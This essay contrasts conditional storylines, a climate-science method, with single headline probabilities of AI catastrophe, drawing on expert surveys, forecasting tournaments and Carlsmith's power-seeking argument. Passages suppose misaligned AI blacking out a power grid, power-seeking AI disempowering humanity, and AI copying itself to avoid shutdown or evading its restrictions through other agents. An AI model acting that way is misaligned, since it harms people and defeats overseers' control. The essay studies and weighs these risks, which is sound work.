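# Conditional storylines as an alternative to headline probabilities of AI catastrophe

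## What is a conditional storyline?

A conditional storyline is a self-consistent causal account of what would follow if a stated event or situation occurred. It does not assign a probability to that starting point. Climate scientists use such accounts to study floods, storms and droughts in a warming world. A writer applying the method to artificial intelligence (AI) might suppose that AI systems already run a country's power grid and are pursuing the wrong goal, then work out, step by step, what happens to the people who depend on the grid.

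The condition is the storyline's starting point. Each causal step after it is a downstream link, and evidence about that step can support or refute it. Upstream uncertainty is doubt about whether the condition will occur, and a storyline does not reduce it.

Arguments about AI risk often start instead from a headline probability, which is a single unconditional probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. People in the field usually call it p(doom). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes p(doom) as a subjective probability with no standard method of calculation, so each figure is one person's judgement. The term "doom" is also loosely defined, but it generally covers human extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity and the collapse of civilisation.

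### Threat models and what they are about

A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, by what route and past which safeguards. *Threat models*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, defines the term more loosely as "a story of how a particular risk (e.g. AI) plays out". It credits the researcher Rohin Shah with an ideal version that combines a development model and a risk model. The development model describes how people come to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans do). The risk model describes how AGI then leads to existential catastrophe. In these terms, a conditional storyline is a risk model whose author takes the development model as given.

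Catastrophe here means harm on the scale of a whole civilisation. An existential catastrophe is worse. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), the philosopher Adam Bales uses Toby Ord's definition, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", which includes extinction, a collapse with no recovery and a permanent dystopian dictatorship. A disaster that killed a great many people would not be existential if humanity could still recover.

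Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. This does not require malice, since a system could black out cities to balance a power grid without intending to hurt anyone. Misuse means that people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch, 2025) divides imagined events in which AI kills all or almost all humans more finely, by whether there was an intent to kill and, if so, whether a state, another institution, an individual or the AI itself had that intent.

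### Conditional and unconditional probability

Take a traveller who has to change trains at a station she knows well. If her first train comes in more than ten minutes late, she will miss the second one nine times in ten. Otherwise she will miss it one time in fifty. Both figures are conditional probabilities, since each holds given something else. Her overall chance of missing the connection is an unconditional probability, and to work it out she needs a further figure, the chance that the first train is late. Writing M for a missed connection and L for a late train, and reading the upright bar as "given":

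P(M) = P(M | L) × P(L) + P(M | not L) × P(not L)

If the first train is late one day in ten, the chance of missing the connection is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9, or about 11 per cent. If it is late every other day, the chance is 46 per cent. A traveller new to the line may have no idea which figure is closer to the truth. She can still be confident that a late train will make her miss the connection, and she can look up the next one before she sets out.

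*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) divides the AI question in much the same way. The paper gives the probability of a specified catastrophe its own symbol, keeps it separate from the description of the pathway, and then considers the chance that humanity escapes every existential outcome given that the catastrophe has happened. It cautions that humanity could also lose control of its future through slow institutional change, without such a catastrophe, so an account that starts from the catastrophe covers only part of the total existential risk. It also cautions that anyone who says a catastrophe led to a later outcome must explain how, because the two occurring together is not enough. A storyline consists entirely of that explanation, so it cannot rest on correlation alone, as a conditional probability can.

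### The climate definition and the Swiss flood

Climate scientists commonly cite the definition in *Storylines* (Shepherd, Boyd and colleagues, 2018), which defines a storyline as a "physically self-consistent unfolding" of past events or plausible future ones. Researchers don't assess the storyline's probability in advance, but try to understand what drives the events and how plausible those drivers are. Events can include long-term trends, and researchers typically build several storylines. *Varieties of approaches to constructing physical climate storylines* (Baldissera Pacchetti, Coulter and colleagues) found that storylines differ in the length of the causal chain, the type of evidence and the use of counterfactuals, meaning changes to what actually happened.

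Shepherd and colleagues open with a flood in the Swiss Alps. On 8 October 2011 a cold front reached Switzerland, and over the next two days northerly winds brought the mountains up to 50 centimetres of new snow, according to PLANAT's *2011*, an entry in the Swiss natural-hazards platform's chronicle. On 10 October a warm front crossed the Alps together with an atmospheric river, a long, narrow band of very moist air. Rössler, Froidevaux and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective analysis of a nonforecasted rain-on-snow flood in the Alps*, found that the freezing level climbed from 1,500 to 3,200 metres in 24 hours, and that the temperature at its fastest rose nine degrees in nine hours. About 100 millimetres of rain a day fell on fresh snow that was already melting. Together, the rain and meltwater flooded parts of the Kander and Lötschen valleys and set off mudflows that blocked roads and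 a tunnel. Nobody was harmed, which Swissinfo's *Swiss learn lessons from 2005 floods* (2011) credited to measures taken after a deadly flood six years earlier.

Some links in this chain are better supported than others. Measurements support the snowfall and the warming. Rössler and colleagues hypothesize that a small local circulation of air fed the rain clouds on one side of the Lötschen Valley, which would explain why that side received so much more rain than the other. They also had to add an assumed sideways flow of water through the snow to make their model's rivers rise as quickly as the real ones did. Fresh snow does not always make a flood worse. *The dual nature role of the snow cover* compares regions of Switzerland that had similar rain on the same day. Shallow snow melted fast and added to the runoff, but where the snow was much thicker, it stored some of the rain and the damage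 was smaller.

To turn this past event into a storyline about the future, Shepherd and colleagues set the condition that the same wind pattern returns in a warmer climate. The air would then hold more moisture, and the same winds would carry more water against the Alps. They expect warming to make such rain-on-snow events less likely in autumn and more likely in winter. In winter the ground may be frozen, which would increase flooding because water would run off instead of soaking in. But winter snow is also colder and needs more heat to melt, which could reduce flooding. The storyline does not settle which effect is larger, but it gives an engineer in the valley a list of what to measure, without anyone having to estimate the chance of that weather returning in any given year.

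### Forecasts, scenarios and fiction

A forecaster says what will happen, and the forecasting system failed to predict the peak of the Swiss flood. When Rössler and colleagues later ran their rebuilt river model on the weather forecast data, it still produced no flood, because the forecast had underestimated both the local rain and the warming. That failure doesn't undermine their causal account of the event, which depends on whether each step happened and was enough to produce the next.

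A writer who declines to give a probability can still have a view on likelihood. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Global-Change Scenarios* ranks statements about the future by confidence, with predictions and forecasts at the top, projections below them and scenarios lower still. But it also says that any serious use of a scenario presumes "some minimal threshold of likelihood", because otherwise the scenario would not be worth anyone's time. The same must be true of storylines, since whoever picks the condition has already judged that it deserves attention, even without giving it a probability.

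The closest term to "conditional storyline" is "scenario", and the two overlap a good deal. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute, took the word from Hollywood. Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, repeat the story that the humorist Leo Rosten suggested it to him, and they quote Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 description of scenarios as "hypothetical sequences of events". Shepherd and colleagues accept that their storylines resemble Kahn's scenarios. Both have to be self-consistent and plausible, and neither is a prediction.

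Still, scenarios are about the future (53 of the 77 definitions that Spaniol and Rowland collected contain that word), while a storyline can be about something that has already happened, like the flood. Climate scientists also tend to keep "scenario" for uncertainty about human choices, such as how much carbon dioxide people will emit, and Shepherd and colleagues use "storyline" for uncertainty about how the physical climate responds. And Kahn did not always set likelihood aside. In their essay for Daedalus' *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), he and Wiener began from a "surprise-free" projection, one that seemed less surprising than any other specific possibility, and described variations around it. A storyline can instead start from a condition that would surprise everyone.

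An account of an AI catastrophe falls between the two. It concerns the future, and much of it depends on what people decide to do, so it resembles one of Kahn's scenarios. But it could follow the climate method in separating the condition from the links and requiring each link to have its own evidence.

That demand also separates a storyline from fiction. H. A. DeWeerd, a RAND analyst who wrote about war-game scenarios, wanted "no great unexplained leaps, no uninvented weapons", nothing that defied gravity and nothing that contradicted the rest of the story. He also wanted an explanation of what had caused any difference from the present. In *Political-Military Scenarios*, DeWeerd (1967) thought a scenario holds up better than a prediction because one weak element matters less when the rest is credible. That seems right for the backdrop to a war game but is wrong for a causal chain, where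 one broken link cuts off everything after it.

DeWeerd was less strict about whether the opening event seemed believable, and gave an example to show why. In 1940 Matthew Ridgway, later a general, wrote a war game that opened with a surprise Japanese air attack on the fleet at Pearl Harbor. His fellow officers thought this was too improbable to base an exercise on. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor a year later. One such case is weak evidence, since nobody has counted the improbable openings that never came true, but it is a reason not to reject a condition just because it sounds far-fetched.

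### The same form in AI

AI researchers already write in forms close to this one. Dakara and Pfau's *AI Risk Concrete Stories* describes narratives of possible AI catastrophes, which are usually meant to make an abstract risk tangible. A story can do that even if there is no evidence for its links. Bales's approach is closer to the climate method. He writes that someone building a threat model about the future can either assess how plausible its claims about that future are or assume they are true, and he calls the second kind of model "conditional". His own model is conditional. He assumes that no single actor will dominate the world in the coming decades, that change will stay slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI agent will pursue a goal without limit. He then asks whether AI could still cause a catastrophe.

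A misalignment storyline can be just two sentences long. Suppose utilities have handed much of the control of a national grid to AI systems that turn out to be optimising for the wrong target. The systems black out whole regions to keep supply and demand in balance, the engineers who once ran the grid by hand have moved on, and the power stays off for longer than hospitals and water pumps can run on their reserves.

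The condition in this example comes from *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which draws twelve concrete scenarios from 130 earlier works. The engineers and the reserves are added for illustration. Each step raises a question that someone could investigate, such as how many days of fuel a hospital keeps or how long it takes to restart a grid by hand.

A misuse storyline starts with people who have a harmful purpose. Suppose a criminal group obtains an AI system that can find and exploit flaws in the software hospitals use. The group locks the records of an entire national health service, hospitals cancel operations and turn ambulances away, and patients die before staff can restore the data.

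Part of this chain has a precedent. Bales cites the WannaCry attack on Britain's National Health Service, which cost £92 million. That is far short of a catastrophe, and a storyline that ended in one would need the remaining links and evidence for each.

Neither example includes an estimate of how likely its first sentence is. A reader who wants to know how worried to be may find that a serious omission, while one who runs a hospital may not miss the number at all. Anyone who writes an AI threat model for both readers has to decide whether to start with a headline probability or with an account like these, which openly assumes its condition.

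## Why are headline probabilities of AI catastrophe contested?

There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so nearly every headline probability starts with asking someone for a number. The answers range from almost zero to almost one. Herrington, in *We made a map of the doom debate*, puts Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, below 0.01 per cent and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy above 99.99 per cent. Published figures differ even for the same person. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives 10 to 20 per cent for Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, while *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives about 50 per cent. Both may be accurate, because people often give a figure without a date and may mean different things by "doom" on different occasions.

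### Surveys and panels

A survey at least asks everyone the same question. In 2023 a team led by Katja Grace asked AI researchers how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered this version of the question, with a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. A minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean. The audience at a public event at Harvard answered a nearly identical question before the event began, and their mean was 50.5 per cent. Much of the gap is probably because they had chosen to attend, though the wording also differed slightly and AI had advanced for two more years.

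Surveys also capture only the views of people who choose to answer. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and about a tenth replied. Their opinions fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people can always switch off, and the other expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with the arguments for worrying. Of the whole sample, 63 per cent had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that explaining these ideas better would help. But the causation could run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read the literature.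 Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came through a single fellowship programme.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, runs a standing panel of experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for only about half the variation in the panel's forecasts. The rest came from each expert's own uncertainty, which a single probability doesn't show.

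The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports an expert panel's forecasts, made in May and June 2026, of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progress to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and at 10 per cent if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. An expert who held both estimates, thought the two cases equally likely and ignored anything in between would report 6 per cent. A reader given only that figure could not tell how much of it reflected a view about danger and how much a view about the speed of progress.

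The panel also forecast the probability of a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert put it at 62 per cent and the median superforecaster at 70. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting things like elections and wars, and they are usually more optimistic than the experts about extinction. They evidently think AI could do harm, but doubt that the harm will reach a civilisational scale.

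### Months of argument, little movement

FRI had already tested whether the optimists and pessimists could persuade each other. Its 2022 tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists and rewarded them for sharing their best arguments. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, while the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views. They suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely about distant dates, when nobody would be around to hold them to their forecasts. In support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not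 about the short run.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports on a smaller project from April and May 2023. It recruited 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" experts, who spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The groups' median estimates started 250-fold apart, at 0.10 per cent for the skeptics and 25 per cent for the concerned group, and ended at 0.12 and 20 per cent. Some of the concerned group's decline had little to do with the debate, since three of its six members who lowered their estimates credited the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to give AI after the release of GPT-4.

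FRI picked these people because they disagreed, so the gap doesn't measure how far experts differ in general. But their disagreement persisted despite effort and good faith. The skeptics put in a median of 80 hours, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Participants also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and might reduce their disagreement. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

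The skeptics and the concerned participants agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. Both groups thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The skeptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, including severe harms short of extinction, at 30 per cent, and the concerned group put it at 40 per cent. Much of their disagreement was about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median skeptic expected this by 2450.

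### Asking the language models

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the 2023 survey question word for word, five times each. Their median answer was 10.0 per cent, and nine in ten models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. Answers from the middle nine-tenths of the human researchers had ranged more widely, from 0 to 70 per cent.

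That result is good evidence of what chatbots tell people about the risk, but poor evidence about the risk itself. Whichever chatbot people ask, they will probably get a figure near 10 per cent and an impression of consensus that doesn't exist among humans. The models learned from much of the same text, including published polls on this question, so their answers aren't independent. In 18 per cent of their explanations, they referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like.

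Kauk found one pattern that simple copying does not obviously explain. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher figures, from about 7 per cent for the cheapest to 13 per cent for the most expensive. Perhaps stronger models have some insight into what they can do, but price is a rough proxy for ability, and developers also train their models differently. Letting a model reason for longer barely changed its best guess. Kauk suggests a better test would be to see whether models still give these answers when their training data leaves out the published estimates.

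### Carlsmith's six premises

Most of these people gave a number without showing how they reached it. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith showed his working in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which breaks one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that all six premises hold.

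| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Versions that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
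| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 per cent and thought he should add a point or two for power-seeking that didn't fit all the premises. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, and he said his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending partly on his mood.

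Carlsmith's table is more useful than its final figure of 5 per cent. The first three premises describe a world with powerful AI that is hard to make safe, and their combined probability is about 21 per cent. Someone who accepted Carlsmith's figures and then learned that these premises were true should put the chance of catastrophe at about 25 per cent, the combined probability of the last three. The 5 per cent is low partly because he doubted that such a world would exist by 2070, which the storyline method treats as upstream uncertainty.

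### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the 2000s, criticises long chains like this one for what he calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". He argues that anyone can make a conclusion look unlikely by dividing the path to it into enough steps. Suppose a cautious person is reluctant to go above 80 per cent for any step, and so assigns 80 per cent to each. Six steps give a combined probability of 26 per cent and twelve give 7 per cent, even if nothing about the world has changed. If the twelve steps are just the original six cut in half, each should get about 89 per cent, but people may not adjust that much.

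Carlsmith discusses this objection and adds two more ways to go wrong. First, it is hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage, governments and companies would presumably have ignored many warnings and might well fail again, so the fifth premise should look more likely than it does today. Second, a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false. For example, someone might build dangerous AI out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore treats the product of his probabilities as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI.

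These errors can change the total a good deal. Raising only the third and fifth premises from 40 to 60 per cent takes it from 5 to almost 12 per cent.

To check his estimate, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. He also wrote a version in which each premise described a way for things to go well. He put little weight on these checks because he had deliberately kept his numbers consistent across the versions and had grown used to thinking in six steps. Giving the long version to one group of people and the short version to another would be a better test.

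The objection also has limits. Some events do require many things to happen, and a short argument can hide some of those steps, which makes the estimate too high. Multiplying is correct if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened, so the critic still has to explain which of Carlsmith's figures is too low and why.

### The case against using the numbers at all

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more basic objection in 2024. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, begins by arguing that a government that restricts what people do owes them reasons. This applies especially when a restriction would burden some people much more than others, as a ban on companies releasing AI models openly would. A probability alone isn't enough, they write, just as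 everyone would ask for evidence if the two of them announced an 80 per cent chance of aliens landing within ten years.

One kind of evidence for a probability is a reference class, a set of similar past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of other drivers in the same city. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but none of these helps much in estimating whether humans will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that how well a reference class fits is a matter of degree, since no event has one correct reference class.

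A forecaster without similar cases could still rely on a tested theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilisation, but scientists have recorded thousands of small impacts and can estimate from them how often a large one should occur. No comparable theory links today's AI to human extinction. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but these estimates rest on much shakier assumptions and don't address whether people could control such an AI.

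That leaves the forecaster's track record, about which Narayanan and Kapoor make their most original argument. They compare two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1 per cent. She overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold, yet this hardly affects her score because such events are rare. They calculate that if the two forecast different sets of events, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to reveal the difference under one standard scoring rule and a trillion under another.

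Much of that figure comes from assuming that the two forecast different events. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and a rough calculation suggests that around a hundred thousand questions would be enough. FRI's tournament had 172, so the conclusion still holds.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. One common scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does better to guess high. Because forecasts about 2100 can't be checked yet, FRI rewarded people for predicting each other's forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that future contestants could aim for the last tournament's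 published median.

They object to governments acting on such forecasts, but not to the forecasts as academic work or as a help to private companies.

### What can be said for the numbers

But governments still have to decide whether to act. Carlsmith writes that people's actions often express "bets" about the future, whether or not they make a forecast. Suppose a safety rule would cost £1 billion and would certainly prevent a catastrophe that a government values at £1 trillion. If the government rejects the rule because it costs too much, it is behaving as though the chance of catastrophe were below one in a thousand. It has still made that judgement if it declines to name a probability, but the judgement is harder for others to see.

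This is a good reply, but it proves less than it seems to. Rejecting the rule shows only that the government's implied probability is below a certain ceiling, and only if the government decides by weighing costs against expected losses, and there are other ways to decide. The need to bet also doesn't make any particular figure reliable.

In a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander argued that if the forecasts are too poor to justify restricting AI, they are also too poor to justify confidence that restrictions are unnecessary or harmful. He would rather governments chose policies that make sense across a range of estimates.

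An explicit number is also easier to criticise. A reader who disagrees with Carlsmith can change one line of the table and see how the result changes, which is not possible with a phrase like "significant risk". Herrington and his colleagues have built an online tool that lets people enter their own probabilities on a branching tree and see which differences account for most of their disagreement. While building it, the group realised they had been assuming that dangerous AI would want to cause harm, and had barely considered that a well-meaning AI might do so by mistake.

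*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, adds that probabilities let people track who turns out to be right. The Forecasting Research Institute has begun to do this. When it published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Superforecasters and specialists had both underestimated AI progress. Across four measures, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and specialists 24.6 per cent. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3 per cent likely.

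Those errors run in the opposite direction to the one Narayanan and Kapoor suspected, but they concern AI's capabilities, not whether it will kill anyone. A superforecaster who underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics could still be right about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between accuracy on the short-run questions and views on long-run risk, so the results can't be used to decide which camp to trust. Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change. Forecasters are starting to build a track record on the first premise in Carlsmith's table but have almost none on the other five.

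### What the disagreement is about

Some of the spread comes from people answering different questions. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger explains that the 2022 tournament asked about extinction and, separately, about the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. For the 2023 project, Rosenberg and colleagues defined catastrophe as extinction, a world economy below $1 trillion a year for a million years, or a population below one million for just as long. If billions of people survived under the permanent control of machines, that would not meet this definition, but it would fit Carlsmith's fifth premise and the wording of the 2023 survey. Carlsmith's 5 per cent and the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent therefore answer different questions. Lohn (2026) confuses the definitions at one point in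 *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, describing the concerned group's 25 per cent as a probability of extinction.

Definitions can't explain the 250-fold gap, because both groups were forecasting the same outcome by the same date. Part of the explanation is missing evidence. The most direct experiment would be to build a very powerful AI and see what it does, but that would be too dangerous if the risk is real. A mathematical model would be safer, but Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, show how much it would have to include to be useful. To test one standard argument that AI will cause human extinction, the model must let the AI take almost anything apart, include outcomes that represent extinction, and give the AI at least one way around its restrictions, such as working through other agents, copying itself or breaking whatever enforces them. It must also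 be simple enough for experts to work out the AI's best strategy. The paper warns that current scientific methods may be unable to detect the danger, if there is one.

Lohn argues that probability suits randomness, like the roll of a die, better than it suits our ignorance about AI catastrophe. He wants policymakers to also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one, using measures called Belief and Plausibility.

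More evidence might not settle the disagreement, because people differ in how much they trust arguments with many steps. The skeptics in the 2023 project assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they doubted that chains of theoretical reasoning were much use for prediction. The concerned group gave such reasoning more weight and started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Breaking the argument into smaller parts doesn't necessarily help. When Herrington and his colleagues published their tree, several commenters objected to the choice of branches. They thought it mattered far more whether governments would agree to a ban, or how fast AI would improve, than whether an AI would understand the danger it was causing.

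A conditional storyline is also an argument with many steps. Leaving out the probability of its condition avoids the dispute over the uncertainty leading up to it, but a skeptic can still distrust everything that follows. In the 2023 project, theoretical arguments rarely moved the skeptics, but they expected to change their minds if someone demonstrated the dangerous behaviour in a real system.

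## How do climate scientists build storylines, and why?

An expert who averages estimates for slow and rapid AI progress gets a figure that describes neither case. Climate scientists have a similar problem with the computer models they use to project the future climate. The models all project that greenhouse gases will keep warming the world, but their projections of how the winds will change differ, and averaging them can produce a pattern that no single model projects. Storylines are one way to deal with these differences.

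### Heat, moisture and wind

Climate scientists divide the effects of warming into two parts. The thermodynamic part covers changes in heat and moisture, such as warmer seas, damper air and melting ice. The dynamic part covers changes in atmospheric circulation, including the jet streams (bands of fast wind high above the ground) and the paths of storms.

Scientists know far more about the thermodynamic part than about changes in the large-scale circulation. Shepherd (2019), in *Storyline approach to the construction of regional climate change information*, points out that accepted theory predicts the thermodynamic changes, observers have detected them and models agree about them. None of this is true of the circulation changes. Theory gives no clear answer because several large effects push the winds in opposite directions and nearly cancel. Winds also vary so much from year to year that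 any trend is hard to detect, and the models' predictions are often sensitive to errors in how they simulate today's winds.

The Clausius-Clapeyron relation, a firmly established part of thermodynamics, implies that air can hold about 7 per cent more water vapour for each degree Celsius of warming. The increases compound, so three degrees gives about 23 per cent. But whether the extra water falls on Spain or Scotland depends on the winds.

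Averaging the models makes this harder to see. Over Europe in winter, some models predict a stronger jet stream and others a weaker one, and the location of the changes also varies between models. Every model shows a significant change somewhere, but much of it cancels out in the average. Shepherd warns that the average may be physically implausible as well as unlikely. Maps of future rainfall have a similar flaw, because the average change must pass through zero between the regions that get wetter and those that get drier. Some models predict that land there will get wetter and others that it will get drier, but a farmer might be falsely reassured by the average of zero.

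Shepherd objects to treating the share of models that agree as a probability, because he thinks this confuses chance with ignorance. Suppose 20 out of 30 models predict a stronger jet stream. That does not mean the chance of one is two in three. Whether a particular winter is stormy is partly a matter of chance, and scientists can estimate the odds from past winters, but how the jet stream responds to warming is a fact that nobody yet knows. The models also share code and errors, so their predictions are not independent evidence.

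Shepherd thinks this uncertainty has led official reports to say too little about atmospheric circulation. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, hardly mentioned it in the main summary of its 2013 report on the physical science. Scientists who state only what they are confident about avoid false alarms, but they also fail to warn about some real dangers. The same report used "unlikely" for any probability up to 33 per cent, and Shepherd asks whether anyone would board an aeroplane with that chance of crashing.

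### Rerunning a storm

For a single extreme event, scientists can get around the disagreement by keeping the winds the same and changing only the climate. In September 2024 Storm Boris brought record rain to central and eastern Europe, and the floods killed 24 people. Athanase, Sánchez-Benítez and colleagues, in *How climate change intensified storm Boris’ extreme rainfall, revealed by near-real-time storylines*, reran the storm in four steps:

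1. They took a reconstruction of the real winds during the storm and kept pushing the winds in their climate model towards it, a technique called nudging. They nudged only wind patterns wider than about 1,000 kilometres, at heights from roughly 3 to 16 kilometres, and let the model work out the rest.
2. They ran the model in today's climate and checked the result. The simulated rainfall peaked at nearly 200 millimetres over five days, against 225 in the weather records.
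3. They imposed the same winds on a preindustrial climate and on one 4°C warmer than that, running each version five times from slightly different starting conditions.
4. They compared the rainfall in the different climates.

Warming to date had added about 9 per cent to the storm's total rainfall and 8 per cent to its peak. The area that received more than 100 millimetres was 18 per cent larger than it would have been in the preindustrial climate.

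Water vapour over the region rose by about 15 per cent, whereas the Clausius-Clapeyron relation would give only about 11 per cent for the local warming of roughly 1.5 degrees. Athanase and colleagues suggest that the difference came from the eastern Mediterranean and the Black Sea, which supplied much of the storm's moisture and had warmed by about two degrees. Rainfall increased less than water vapour did, so the amount of moisture in the air isn't enough to predict the rain.

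The results for the future were less clear. In the 4°C climate, the area with more than 100 millimetres of rain grew by a further 14 per cent, but total rainfall rose by only 2 per cent, which could easily be noise. The rain and the rising air that produced it also moved slightly north-east, because the nudging had left smaller air movements free to respond to the extra heat and moisture. Scientists can therefore separate the effects of wind and warmth only approximately, even in an experiment designed to do so.

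The study used one model, which divides the atmosphere into cells about 100 kilometres wide, too coarse to capture the effect of individual mountains on rain. The study also cannot show whether warming will make such winds more or less common. A separate analysis found that climate change had made rainfall like this about twice as likely, according to WBHM's *Europe's intense rainfall in September twice as likely thanks to climate change*. Climate scientists have argued about whether to ask how warming changed a particular event or how much it changed the odds of such events, but the answers don't conflict.

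The method also works for heatwaves. In *The European summer heatwave of 2019*, Klimiuk, Ludwig and colleagues (2025) simulated the July 2019 heatwave in five climates, from preindustrial conditions to 4°C of global warming. The heatwave in central Europe warmed two to three times as much as the world did, so in the warmest climate human activity added 8 to 12°C. They also fed the global results into regional models with much finer grids, and these models matched temperatures at German weather stations better than the global model did.

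The pseudo-global-warming method also holds the winds fixed but needs less computing power. Scientists take the real weather at the edges of a regional model and add the average changes in temperature and moisture from global models. A Spanish team used this method to study the floods that hit Valencia in October 2024. Science Media Centre Spain (2026) reports that warming had increased the intensity of the rain by 21 per cent and the area receiving more than 180 millimetres by 56 per cent. The increase in intensity is about twice what the Clausius-Clapeyron relation would give for global warming so far. The relation is a good reason to expect heavier rain, but scientists still have to simulate the storm to find out how much heavier.

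### Four futures for Mediterranean winters

Rerunning an old storm doesn't show how the winds will change. In the simplest storyline for the future, scientists assume that the winds will stay the same. Shepherd considers this a reasonable starting assumption and notes that all the predicted changes in extremes in a main table of the IPCC's 2013 summary were based on it.

Zappa and Shepherd (2017), in *Storylines of atmospheric circulation change for European regional climate impact assessment*, built storylines in which the winds change. They looked outside Europe for what might explain why models disagree about European winters, and chose three "remote drivers". The first is how much more the air high above the tropics warms than the world as a whole, and the second is how much more the Arctic does. The third is the change in the stratospheric polar vortex, a ring of westerly winds that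 circles the Arctic far above the weather.

They took 32 climate models and compared the cold seasons (November to April) of 2070–2100, under high emissions, with those of 1960–90. They then divided each model's changes by its global warming. Without that step, models with a warmer Arctic also tend to have warmer air above the tropics, simply because they warm more everywhere. The correlation between the two was 0.7 before the division and 0.04 after it, so Zappa and Shepherd could treat them as separate sources of uncertainty. Finally, they fitted an equation for each place on the map:

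C / G = a + bP + cT + dV + e

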